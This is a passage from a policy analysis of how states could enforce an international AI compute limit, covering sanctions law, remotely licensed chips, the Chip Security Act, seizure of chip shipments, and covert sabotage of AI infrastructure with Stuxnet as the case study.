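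Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, treaties don't bind outsiders without their consent, so a non-member's training run is not a legal wrong that would justify countermeasures. Members could still use retorsion or go to the Security Council, which can order sanctions against a "threat to the peace" even if the target has broken no rule, and whose orders override other treaties. In 2004, the Council used its power over such threats to require every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. It could impose a compute limit on outsiders in the same way, if no permanent member vetoed it.

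### How far American emergency powers reach

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a serious threat that comes mainly from abroad, the president can use the act to freeze foreign property and prohibit transactions without asking Congress. A president who believed a foreign company was training a dangerous model could do this within a day.

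On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the act doesn't allow the president to impose tariffs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which the act grants, from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress. Asset freezes and transaction bans don't depend on the power to tax, so the second and third phases of the distillation plan would still be possible.

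The ruling removes a flexible intermediate penalty, because a president can no longer use the act to threaten a country with a 10 percent tariff one week and 20 percent the next. Other laws allow tariffs but usually require an investigation first. In July, the administration used one such law, Section 301 of the Trade Act, to impose an additional 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

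Two older limits could matter more for AI. The act covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so it gives the president little power over an American company that breaks a compute limit at home. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on the Chinese video app TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption protects the weights of a published AI model.

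### Retaliation, third countries and hardened targets

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the government freeze the assets of people and companies that help make or carry out foreign sanctions against China, refuse them visas, and forbid Chinese firms to deal with them. It also bans organizations from complying with such sanctions and lets the victims sue those that do in Chinese courts. When China sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio in October 2024 over sales to Taiwan, the company lost its main supply of batteries and had to ration them to customers. China can also respond through its export control law, which Lawfare describes as closely following the American one, with a similar blacklist.

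Beijing has so far responded more cautiously to sanctions over AI. After the action against Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, the commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures". Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that the ministry also asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' new AI dialogue. The sanctions hit only five small entities, which did not justify a trade war. Full sanctions on DeepSeek or Moonshot, which the ministry would probably see as an attack on a national industry, could bring a very different response.

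Secondary sanctions subject companies in third countries to conflicting laws. If the United States fully sanctioned Moonshot, a Singapore bank that kept its account could lose the ability to handle dollars, while a bank that closed it could face a lawsuit in China. Most banks would probably close the account. After Washington restored its Iran sanctions in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to obey them, but the French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway. This showed the power of secondary sanctions, but it also gave Europe and China a reason to build payment systems outside American control. A government that needs allies for later enforcement steps might not want to threaten their banks first.

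Sanctions can also make a violator harder to deal with. A private AI company that loses its foreign investors and customers has to turn to its own government for money, and may end up working for the military it was accused of helping. Its managers then have less to lose from the next enforcement step. Visa bans carry a similar risk, because a researcher on a visa blacklist can't easily accept the asylum or safer job that the MIRI draft would offer.

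## Switching chips off remotely and seizing them in transit

Sanctions make an illegal AI project more expensive but leave its chips running. Enforcers have two ways to take computing power away without secrecy or an attack. They can refuse to renew a license that a chip needs to work, or seize chips on their way to the violator. Refusing a license works only on chips with a built-in lock, while seizure works on any chip but usually needs the consent of the country whose port the chips pass through or whose ship carries them.

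### How a renewable license works

In offline licensing, each chip contains a counter and a protected circuit that checks digital signatures. A licensing authority uses a secret key to sign a license, a short file that allows the chip to perform a certain number of operations or run until a certain date. The chip checks the signature without an internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a courier can therefore deliver the license to an offline data center. When the license runs out, the chip shuts down or slows sharply until a new one arrives.

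*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers an expiring license the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. A chip that shut down on a "stop" command would be simpler, but its owner controls what information reaches it and could block the command.

A license can enforce a limit on training only if it expires before the chips can finish a forbidden run. By the faster of the earlier estimates, a license under MIRI's limit could last at most 12 days for 1,000 H100s and three hours for 100,000. The largest data centers would need new licenses throughout the day, and a failure at the licensing office could accidentally shut those data centers down.

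The size of the slowdown matters too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND design in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would still do the work of 1,000, enough to cross the limit within a month. Enforcers would have to shut down a cluster that large completely or get inspectors inside within that month.

The counter records how much a chip computes but not what the computation is for. The authority needs other evidence to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use, and withholding a license stops both.

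### Who holds the keys

*Resourced Authority* (2026) calls the signing key "the locus of governance authority". If the United States alone held the keys, it could halt licensed chips in any country, while nobody else could halt American ones. This would amount to an export control that continued after the sale. It could enforce a compute limit on other countries but not on the United States.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could instead require approval from several independent parties. If all of them must sign, any one can halt the chip by withholding its signature. Britain and the United States used a physical version of this arrangement from 1959 to 1963, when crews in England could launch Thor nuclear missiles only if a British and an American officer each turned a key.

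The number of signatures required changes how the system fails. Suppose each keyholder independently has a 2 percent chance each month of refusing to sign for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute.

| Signatures needed | Chance of at least one unjustified shutdown in a year | What a violator that holds one key needs to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 38% | The other keyholder's signature |
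| All of five | 70% | All four other signatures |
| Any three of five | Less than 0.1% | Two allies |

Requiring three of five signatures almost eliminates shutdowns over unrelated disputes, but a great power could probably find two allies. Refusals would also come in blocs, so the 0.1 percent figure is too optimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that researchers have proposed dividing this authority among governments but have not worked out the details.

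### Keeping a departing state from racing

The MIRI draft relies on a departing state to hand over or disable its large clusters, but a state that leaves in order to race might refuse. Scher and colleagues mention three safeguards that would depend less on that state's cooperation: mutual off-switches between the United States and China, licenses that several countries must approve, and placing chips in third countries.

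A mutual switch would be the fastest way to stop a violation, but a state planning a war could begin by turning off its rival's AI. A license that expires after some days is less useful for a surprise attack, because the victim can keep using its chips and respond before the license expires. A violator gets the same extra time, so a license short enough to stop a large training run would also be the most dangerous in a crisis. Multilateral licenses would involve countries with less interest in a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, but a unanimity rule would give more countries a veto.

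Placing chips in third countries needs no new technology. The owner would use its chips over a network, and the host could cut the power if the owner withdrew from the treaty. Iran accepted something similar when it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia under the 2015 nuclear deal. But the host would have physical access to the machines that run the owner's models. In a dispute, the United States and China would also both put pressure on the host, and few countries could satisfy both.

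States could adopt any of these controls gradually. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that the parties take turns placing part of their hardware under a binding commitment. If each turn covered 5 percent of a country's chips and one country stopped cooperating, the other would have committed a share of its chips only 5 percentage points larger.

### What the technology can do in 2026

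Remote locks already work on simpler machines. In 2022, Russian troops took farm equipment worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine. Some of it ended up in Chechnya, where nobody could use it because the dealer had locked it remotely. An AI chip needs a much stronger lock, since a government might spend years trying to defeat it.

*Embedded Off-Switches* describes a design with thousands of redundant security blocks throughout the chip. It also warns that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace older chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test an add-on for existing chips in less than two years. The add-on would combine a secure processor with an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance* still listed development time as a central unresolved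 constraint.

Location checks are much closer to wide use. A trusted server sends the chip a request, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometers away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

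In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits but does not switch the chips off. By November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 percent of Epoch AI's count of the world's advanced AI chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, wanted rules to track exported AI chips and to keep unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster conceded that a startup lock would be harder to build than tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced that month, focuses on the chips' location.

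According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the original Senate bill would have given exporters 180 days to add location checks and required them to report diversion or tampering. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to approve a slower version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported covered chips. The department can choose on-site audits, certification by American companies that control the chips, location checks through a trusted server, or another method.

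In *The Chip Security Act*, supporters of the bill of the same name at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quote a clause under which it cannot be read as requiring features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". With that clause, the act would help officials discover a violation but give them no new way to stop one.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9, 2026 that Congress was on track to pass the act and two related bills within days. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed all three on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). On December 8, House leaders included them in the final text of the annual defense bill, which the House could vote on that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set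 to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). One of the related bills would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's version asks for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, and that its one-year deadline is too slow for AI. Commerce could fix both problems without a new law, because it writes the detailed rules and can act before the deadline.

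### How Nvidia and China have reacted

Nvidia first resisted the idea. In August 2025 it said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It compared a built-in switch to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with government-held keys. A researcher found a serious flaw in that chip. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

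On November 30, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in Congress, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. In May 2025 Huang had reported "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on December 3, 2026, he told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026).

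China objected before any such requirement existed. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. When senators moved to attach the three chip bills to the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called the bills a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The regulator's complaint may have been partly tactical, but Chinese officials have good reason to avoid depending on chips that Washington could turn off.

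### Objections to hardware locks

A flaw in a widely used lock could affect millions of chips at once, and a criminal or enemy who stole the signing key might be able to shut down other people's data centers. Redundant security blocks and shared keys reduce these dangers, and independent experts could examine the design before governments relied on it, but none of these measures can rule out a flaw. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced governments. The MIRI draft therefore starts with inspectors who have ongoing physical access to the chips, and leaves on-chip controls for later. A lock alone may deter smugglers and companies, but against a great power it would need to be used alongside inspectors.

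Older chips without locks are a separate problem, though *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that their share will fall as governments require locks on new chips. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had a lock, older chips would make up an eighth of the stock after three years. This decline would help a government that wanted to control most of the world's compute. It would help much less with enforcing a fixed limit, because even 1 percent of today's 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, and a violator needs far fewer. Treaty members would have to find the older chips and supervise them in person, or buy and destroy them.

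Locks also give buyers a reason to prefer unlocked chips from another country. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks would allow Washington to approve more exports, so fewer customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. That could well be true of a company in Malaysia that mainly wants good chips quickly. The argument is less convincing for the Chinese government, which objects to American control itself. A shared switch would answer that objection better because Beijing would also hold a key, but Chinese officials would still have to trust hardware designed by an American company.

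*Hardware-Level Governance* considers the main objection to remote shutdown political. Whoever can disable chips remotely gains leverage that many countries will find unacceptable. An American president could threaten an ally's data centers during a trade dispute. Allies have some reason to worry, since in March 2025 the United States briefly cut Ukraine off from its intelligence and some satellite images while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia. Even a treaty that required a finding from inspectors first could not physically make a government sign with its key. With enough keyholders and a majority rule, one government's refusal would do little harm, but a violator could then use the same rule to protect itself.

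### Seizing chips on the way

Where chips have no lock, enforcers can still intercept them before they reach the data center. The main model is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related equipment. More than 100 states, not including China, have endorsed it. They share intelligence, train together and promise to act against suspicious cargo within existing law, but the initiative gives them no new right to board ships.

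In December 2002, Spanish forces stopped the *So San* and found 15 North Korean Scud missiles hidden under bags of cement. They could lawfully board the ship because it flew no flag to show its nationality. But no law prohibited North Korea from selling the missiles to Yemen, so the United States let the ship deliver them.

The best-known success came in October 2003. American and British intelligence learned that the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. At the German government's request, the owner sent the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed the parts. In December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American officials credited the seizure, but Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure probably strengthened a case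 that Libyan leaders were already considering.

Consent matters because a ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the country whose flag it flies. Warships may board without that country's permission in a few cases, such as suspected piracy or a ship without a nationality, but carrying AI chips isn't one of them. Boarding a foreign ship by force without consent would therefore usually be illegal, which is one reason the MIRI draft puts interdiction among its Protective Actions. If the flag state agrees, the same seizure becomes ordinary law enforcement. This is also true if the port state agrees, because a country has much broader powers over cargo in its own ports, where customs officers can search and seize it under national law.

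Countries can give that consent in advance. Under a 2004 agreement with Liberia, which has one of the world's largest ship registries, American officers may board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction if Liberia doesn't answer their request within two hours of acknowledging it. In 2017 the Security Council went further and required states to seize any ship in their ports if they had reasonable grounds to believe it had helped North Korea evade sanctions. Members of a compute treaty could adopt similar rules for chips, but those rules would not cover ships from countries outside the treaty.

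Most valuable electronics travel by air, so airports matter more than warships for intercepting chips. A large cargo plane can carry about 50 Grace Blackwell systems, although each weighs nearly two tonnes and, as Huang argued in 2025, won't fit in a backpack. Each system holds 72 chips, so the plane would carry 3,600, equal to roughly 8,000 H100s. Once installed, they could cross MIRI's limit within four days. A state may order a suspicious aircraft in its airspace to land, but international law forbids it to shoot at a civilian one, so officials would have to find the cargo before takeoff or after landing.

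In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in a smuggling case. Other countries may not be willing to enforce American rules. Singapore, for example, maintains that it need not enforce another country's unilateral export controls. In February 2025, it charged three men over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, but the charge was fraud, for allegedly lying to the suppliers about where the servers would end up. An agreed international limit would make it easier for a port state to seize chips because they were shipped in violation of that limit.

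A mistaken search can do lasting diplomatic damage. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship waited at sea for about three weeks before China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. Inspectors found none of the suspected chemicals. Washington refused to apologize, and Chinese officials still cite the incident as an example of American bullying. Interdiction would also do little against chips that China makes and installs at home.

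### Why agreed, automatic and reversible steps may be more believable

A keyholder can let a license expire without ordering an attack, so this threat is far easier to carry out than an air strike. As with the snapback procedure for Iran, the penalty takes effect unless the other parties agree to prevent it.

Enforcers need less proof when they can reverse the action. Suppose, in the units of the earlier example, that wrongly suspending a license for a week does 2 units of harm and suspending a real violator's license does 10 units of good. The required probability of guilt is 2/12, or 17 percent, compared with 50 percent for sanctions, so a single alarm would be enough. An innocent owner would get its chips back undamaged but might deserve compensation for the lost week.

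Prior agreement also makes it easier for the target to give way, because following a procedure its leaders had accepted is less humiliating than obeying an ultimatum. Small suspensions could make the threat of larger ones believable. If the keyholders had repeatedly shut sites, including their own, for a day over late declarations, a company would have reason to expect a longer shutdown for a serious breach.

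These advantages shrink as more depends on the chips. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all use the same data centers, a shutdown could do enormous harm, and the target might treat it as an attack. Separate licenses for each site would let the keyholders halt one suspicious cluster without shutting down the rest. They would also have to prepare for retaliation, since a government whose chips had been shut off could withhold its own signature.

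The states most willing to accept remote locks on their chips are probably those least likely to cheat. A government that planned to race could refuse to join, or first build a stock of chips without locks. But if a government accepted the locks and then disabled them, it could hardly claim to have misunderstood a threshold or missed a deadline. Other states would have stronger evidence of its intentions, and a better case for harsher measures, than if its chips had never had locks.

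## Covert sabotage of AI infrastructure

A government determined to train an illegal model could avoid chips with remote locks, absorb the sanctions and keep inspectors out. Other states might then try covert denial, which means secretly degrading or disabling AI infrastructure without acknowledging their role. They could target the training process, the chips, the electricity supply or the supply chain behind them.

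### What secrecy adds

Leaders will find it hard not to retaliate if their citizens have watched a foreign missile hit a data center. If sabotage merely makes the data center perform badly, they can treat it as a technical problem, and the attacking state can stop at any time without seeming to retreat. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes this kind of deniability from real doubt about who was responsible. A state can deny an attack that everyone knows it carried out, and the denial may still help both sides avoid a fight. In one of the paper's examples, Israel stayed silent for more than a decade about its 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, and Syria never retaliated.

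The immediate aim of sabotage is delay. Spoiling a training run sets the violator back by roughly the time it has already spent on the run. With 1,000 H100s, a run up to the MIRI draft's limit takes about a month, so the violator would lose at most about that long and could then start again. Losing chips or factory equipment would delay it longer, because it would have to find replacements under an embargo.

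Sabotage can also prove that outsiders can reach the project. A developer that has found one intrusion can't be sure it has found them all. Delaney suggests that a state might merely claim to have planted flaws in a rival's model, which could keep the rival from trusting the model with sensitive work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want states to get better at disrupting AI projects with cyberattacks so that they don't have to use missiles. They expect some of these operations to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout".

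### Stuxnet

No government is known to have sabotaged another country's AI project, so the main evidence comes from Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel have never officially acknowledged making it. Most of the history comes from journalists, especially David Sanger of the New York Times, and from security companies that examined the code.

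*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts that the administration of George W. Bush saw two bad ways to deal with Iran's plant at Natanz. It could support an Israeli air strike, but the war in Iraq had made another use of force politically untenable. Or it could keep negotiating, which might give Iran time to expand the plant and would not reassure Israel. Bush reportedly told his staff that he needed a third option. The military's Strategic Command suggested a cyber operation. American and Israeli agencies spent several years preparing it under the name Olympic Games, and Barack Obama continued it when he became president.

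The software made centrifuges break while the control room displayed normal readings. The planners wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own mistakes, and Aanonsen reports that the plant's managers attributed the damage to human error.

The operation stayed secret until June 2010, when a security company in Belarus found the code on a customer's computer in Iran. By then the code had spread far beyond Natanz. It infected more than 60,000 computers, over half of them in Iran and the rest in countries including India, Indonesia, Germany and the United States. It did little harm outside Natanz because its makers had written it for one kind of installation. A more careless design could have damaged factories in countries outside the dispute.

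Iranian officials played the attack down. The head of the atomic energy agency said in November 2010 that his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. A few days later, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Iran did not respond with military force, but it invested heavily in its own hackers. American officials blamed it for a 2012 attack that erased data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and for a long campaign against American banks. Iran had other grievances by then, including new sanctions and the murders of several nuclear scientists, so Stuxnet can't explain all of this.

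Later sabotage at Natanz had a clearer drawback. It was meant to slow Iran's nuclear program, but it gave Iran's leaders an occasion to take the program closer to a bomb. In April 2021 an explosion cut the plant's power and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, and two days later it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, a level it had never reached before.

### How much delay Stuxnet caused

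Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred the figure of 1,000 from international inspectors' reports, which showed that Iran had removed and replaced about that many centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The plant had 8,692 installed at the time. These machines often failed anyway, at up to 10 percent a year, so about 220 might have broken in an ordinary three months, well below 1,000. But most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, and a batch of badly made parts could also have caused it. Albright and colleagues thought this less likely because it didn't explain why the machines had run for months before failing.

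"Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?" concludes that the attack failed if its goal was to destroy all the plant's centrifuges, but may have succeeded for a while if the goal was to break a limited number of them without being detected.

Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused differ widely. Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, though these officials had an interest in a high figure. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton 2017) puts it at less than three months. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay 2013) found at best "a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment.

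In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Barzashka goes furthest, calling the evidence of any serious impact circumstantial and suggesting that the operation may even have helped Iran. According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), she reasons that the attack exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and that Iran had more centrifuges afterward than before.

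Iran's production figures support the skeptics, but not decisively. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but no one can say by how much. The operation may also have helped persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz in those years. If so, centrifuge counts don't measure its main benefit.

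Slayton also thinks Stuxnet cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, mostly because they needed human spies to learn how the plant worked. Engineers never write down much of that knowledge. But the nuclear program mattered so much to both sides that the expense was small by comparison, and she warns that a determined state may be willing to pay it again.

Her analysis could make AI projects look easier to sabotage than Natanz, because she finds that breaking into an information system is much cheaper than damaging machinery through one, and a training run is itself a computation. But a developer whose run fails still has its chips and data, so it can repeat the run more easily than Iran could replace its centrifuges.

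### A penalty that nobody knows about

A penalty deters violators only if they expect it, and sabotage that looks like bad luck doesn't change what they expect. While Stuxnet went undetected, as its makers intended, Iran's leaders had no particular reason to fear another attack, so the operation could slow their program but couldn't deter them from continuing it.

Revealing the sabotage would correct this, but it would also give up the advantages of secrecy. The target's leaders would be under pressure to retaliate, and its engineers would look for the weakness and fix it. Disclosing a cyber capability can therefore weaken the threat to use it again. An article in War on the Rocks contrasts this with a missile test, which shows that a weapon works without making it useless.

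A partial solution is for the target's leaders to know about the sabotage while its public doesn't. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's *Covert Communication* argues that secret actions can send credible signals, contrary to the common view. In one of its examples, Richard Nixon hid the bombing of Cambodia from Americans but could not hide it from the North Vietnamese forces under the bombs. In their account, a covert action can be convincing because a rival can see that the sponsor spent resources on it, risked retaliation and would face trouble at home if the secret came out.

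Rivals have sometimes helped each other keep such secrets. A review in Lawfare of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* describes air combat between Soviet and American pilots during the Korean War. Both governments knew about it and kept quiet because publicity might have forced them into a larger war.

In Korea, governments controlled most of the information, but private companies run the largest American AI projects. An engineer who found signs of Chinese sabotage at one of them might tell colleagues, customers or a newspaper within days, so sabotage that Beijing intended as a quiet warning to Washington could easily become a public scandal. Similar sabotage of a state-run Chinese laboratory would be more likely to stay secret.

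Even a signal that stays secret as intended reaches only one government. Other states considering a secret cluster would see a violation with no visible response. They might conclude that the enforcers were bluffing, even though the enforcers were already sabotaging the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage must be "common knowledge", which fits poorly with operations designed to leave few traces. A state could try to reconcile the two by announcing its general readiness while hiding each operation. American officials have done something like this. Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops* (2020) cites disclosures of operations against Iran and Russia, and leaks about plans to target senior Russian leaders if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election. It describes the leaks as riskier than the disclosures, because the public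 would then expect a response. Under a compute limit, a government that had made such a threat might have to reveal its sabotage to show that it had followed through.

### The MIRI draft's public statement

Secrecy also conflicts with the public statement that Scher and colleagues require for every Protective Action. They let a state delay the statement for security reasons, but a target that doesn't know who is attacking it, or why, can't know how to make them stop. The treaty's Executive Council can't judge whether an action was proportionate if no one has told it about the action.

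One compromise would be to notify the target privately and send the Council a sealed report when the operation begins, with publication later. The target would then know what it had to do, and its leaders could comply without public embarrassment. But the notice would alert its engineers, so this would only work for sabotage that remains effective once discovered. It would also fail if the target were the United States or China, since each sits on the Council and would receive the sealed report.

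### Faults that look like sabotage

Large training runs fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most involved faulty hardware. Even without a fault, developers can't predict exactly how good a model will be. Hendrycks and colleagues think an attacker could use this unpredictability as cover. It also means engineers may suspect an attack where there was none.

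How a developer interprets a failure will depend on what it already believes. Suppose a serious failure occurs in 10 percent of months without interference and in 50 percent of months when a rival is attempting sabotage. In calm times, the developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance of such an attempt in any month. After a serious failure, it should raise that to 21 percent. In a crisis it might start at 40 percent, and the same failure would then bring it to 77 percent. A government that would have ordered repairs in the first case might order retaliation in the second, based on the same physical evidence.

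In February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbor, killing about 260 sailors. A naval inquiry blamed a mine, newspapers blamed Spain, and the United States was at war with Spain by the end of April. A 1976 study for the US Navy concluded that a fire in the ship's coal bunker had probably caused the explosion.

A victim that mistakes sabotage for malfunction, as the managers at Natanz did, is unlikely to retaliate, but it also misses any warning the sabotage was meant to send. The victim can also blame the wrong country. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing. An American laboratory that found an intruder would probably suspect China first, and Russia might be happy not to correct it.

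Governments could reduce these dangers through confidential contact. A state could ask its rival about a failure before reacting, perhaps through the new incident channel between the United States and China. The answer would have limited value, since a state responsible for sabotage would also deny it.

### The evidence on escalation

Surveys suggest that people react less strongly to a cyberattack than to a bomb that does the same damage. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to Americans, varying the means of attack but not the effects. Respondents were markedly less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak, after the cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading.

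Sukin and Hedgecock found that deniable attacks made cadets at the US Military Academy more likely to want an escalatory response, but the responses they chose were milder. The study gave the cadets scenarios in which an attacker used either cyber operations or a proxy group, both of which make an attack easier to deny. Peace Research Center Prague's *Research on gray-zone conflicts* gives the number of participants as 735. Sukin and Hedgecock's explanation is that near the bottom of the escalation ladder, moving up a step carries little risk and doing nothing may invite more attacks, while near the top, both sides have much more to lose from another step.

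If governments behave like the cadets, covert sabotage would make a series of small clashes more likely and a sudden large one less likely. The small clashes would still be dangerous in a long dispute, because they can add up to a large escalation.

Open denials seem to help less when the evidence is strong. In other survey experiments, Americans read that Iran had sunk two U.S. oil tankers. When Iran denied it, support for air strikes fell by 22 percent. When satellite images, witnesses and foreign intelligence all pointed to Iran, the denial had less than a quarter of that effect. A saboteur's denial may therefore do little to calm a government with good forensic experts.

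The ability to sabotage a rival covertly may also make a government overconfident. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a crisis wargame with 580 players in which teams could have secret means of disrupting the enemy's nuclear command systems, or weaknesses in their own. Players who feared for their own systems didn't rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who trusted their cyber capability too much and so attacked the enemy's forces more aggressively. A government that believed it could secretly disable a rival's AI project might take similar risks in the rest of the dispute.

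Past cyber operations have mostly not led to escalation, but they have rarely coerced a rival either. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and judged that only 11 had won a concession. A review of Slayton's work for H-Diplo/ISSF adds that damaging operations meant to compel an opponent are rare and much less effective than other forms of pressure. Some scholars think cyber operations can even ease tensions, because they let leaders respond to a provocation without bombing. Bush's search for a third option fits this idea.

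### Would it stay calm when the stakes are higher?

The cases in this record mostly involved espionage, vandalism and limited disruption. Sukin and Hedgecock note that states tend to choose deniable methods for lower-stakes disputes that aren't worth a large war. The lack of escalation may therefore be due more to the low stakes than to the methods. A state that believed its survival depended on finishing or stopping an AI project would face a different decision from any government in the data.

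The Atlantic Council similarly distinguishes everyday competition from military crises. It notes that cyber campaigns have not led to armed conflict in everyday competition, but that there is no such evidence for crises, where it expects a higher risk of unintended escalation. Delaney adds that AI data centers increasingly support the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to delay one training run might look like an attempt to disarm the country.

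Iran's restraint after Stuxnet is also weak evidence of how a nuclear power would react. The firebreak would probably still make secret sabotage less dangerous than a missile strike with the same effect, but this is only modestly reassuring because such a strike could start a nuclear war.

Cyber sabotage may also be too slow when the stakes are high. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose argument Aanonsen summarizes, thinks that making a cyber operation faster, more powerful or more controllable tends to weaken the other two qualities. Stuxnet was fairly powerful and controlled, but took years to prepare. Enforcers who began planning only when they discovered a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would probably be too late. If they hurried, they would be more likely to fail or to damage something else.

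Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, replied that such operations have looked weak partly because states have been unwilling to risk more. He expects governments in more desperate situations to take more risks and cause worse effects. If he is right, sabotage of AI projects could be both more effective and more dangerous than one would expect from past operations.

Gaining access to foreign AI companies in advance could save enforcers time, but Slayton's analysis shows why it would be risky. Spying on a system and preparing to damage it look alike to the defender, because they differ in the intruder's intent. A company that discovered the intrusion, even outside a crisis, might assume that an attack had begun. Secret sabotage therefore seems best suited to a slow project in a weaker state, such as a hidden data center still under construction, because enforcers have months to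 prepare and the target is less able to retaliate.

### What international law allows

Three rules of international law limit sabotage in peacetime. States must respect each other's sovereignty over their territory, must not coercively intervene in each other's affairs, and, under the UN Charter, must not use force against each other. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by legal experts, is the usual starting point for applying existing law to cyber operations.

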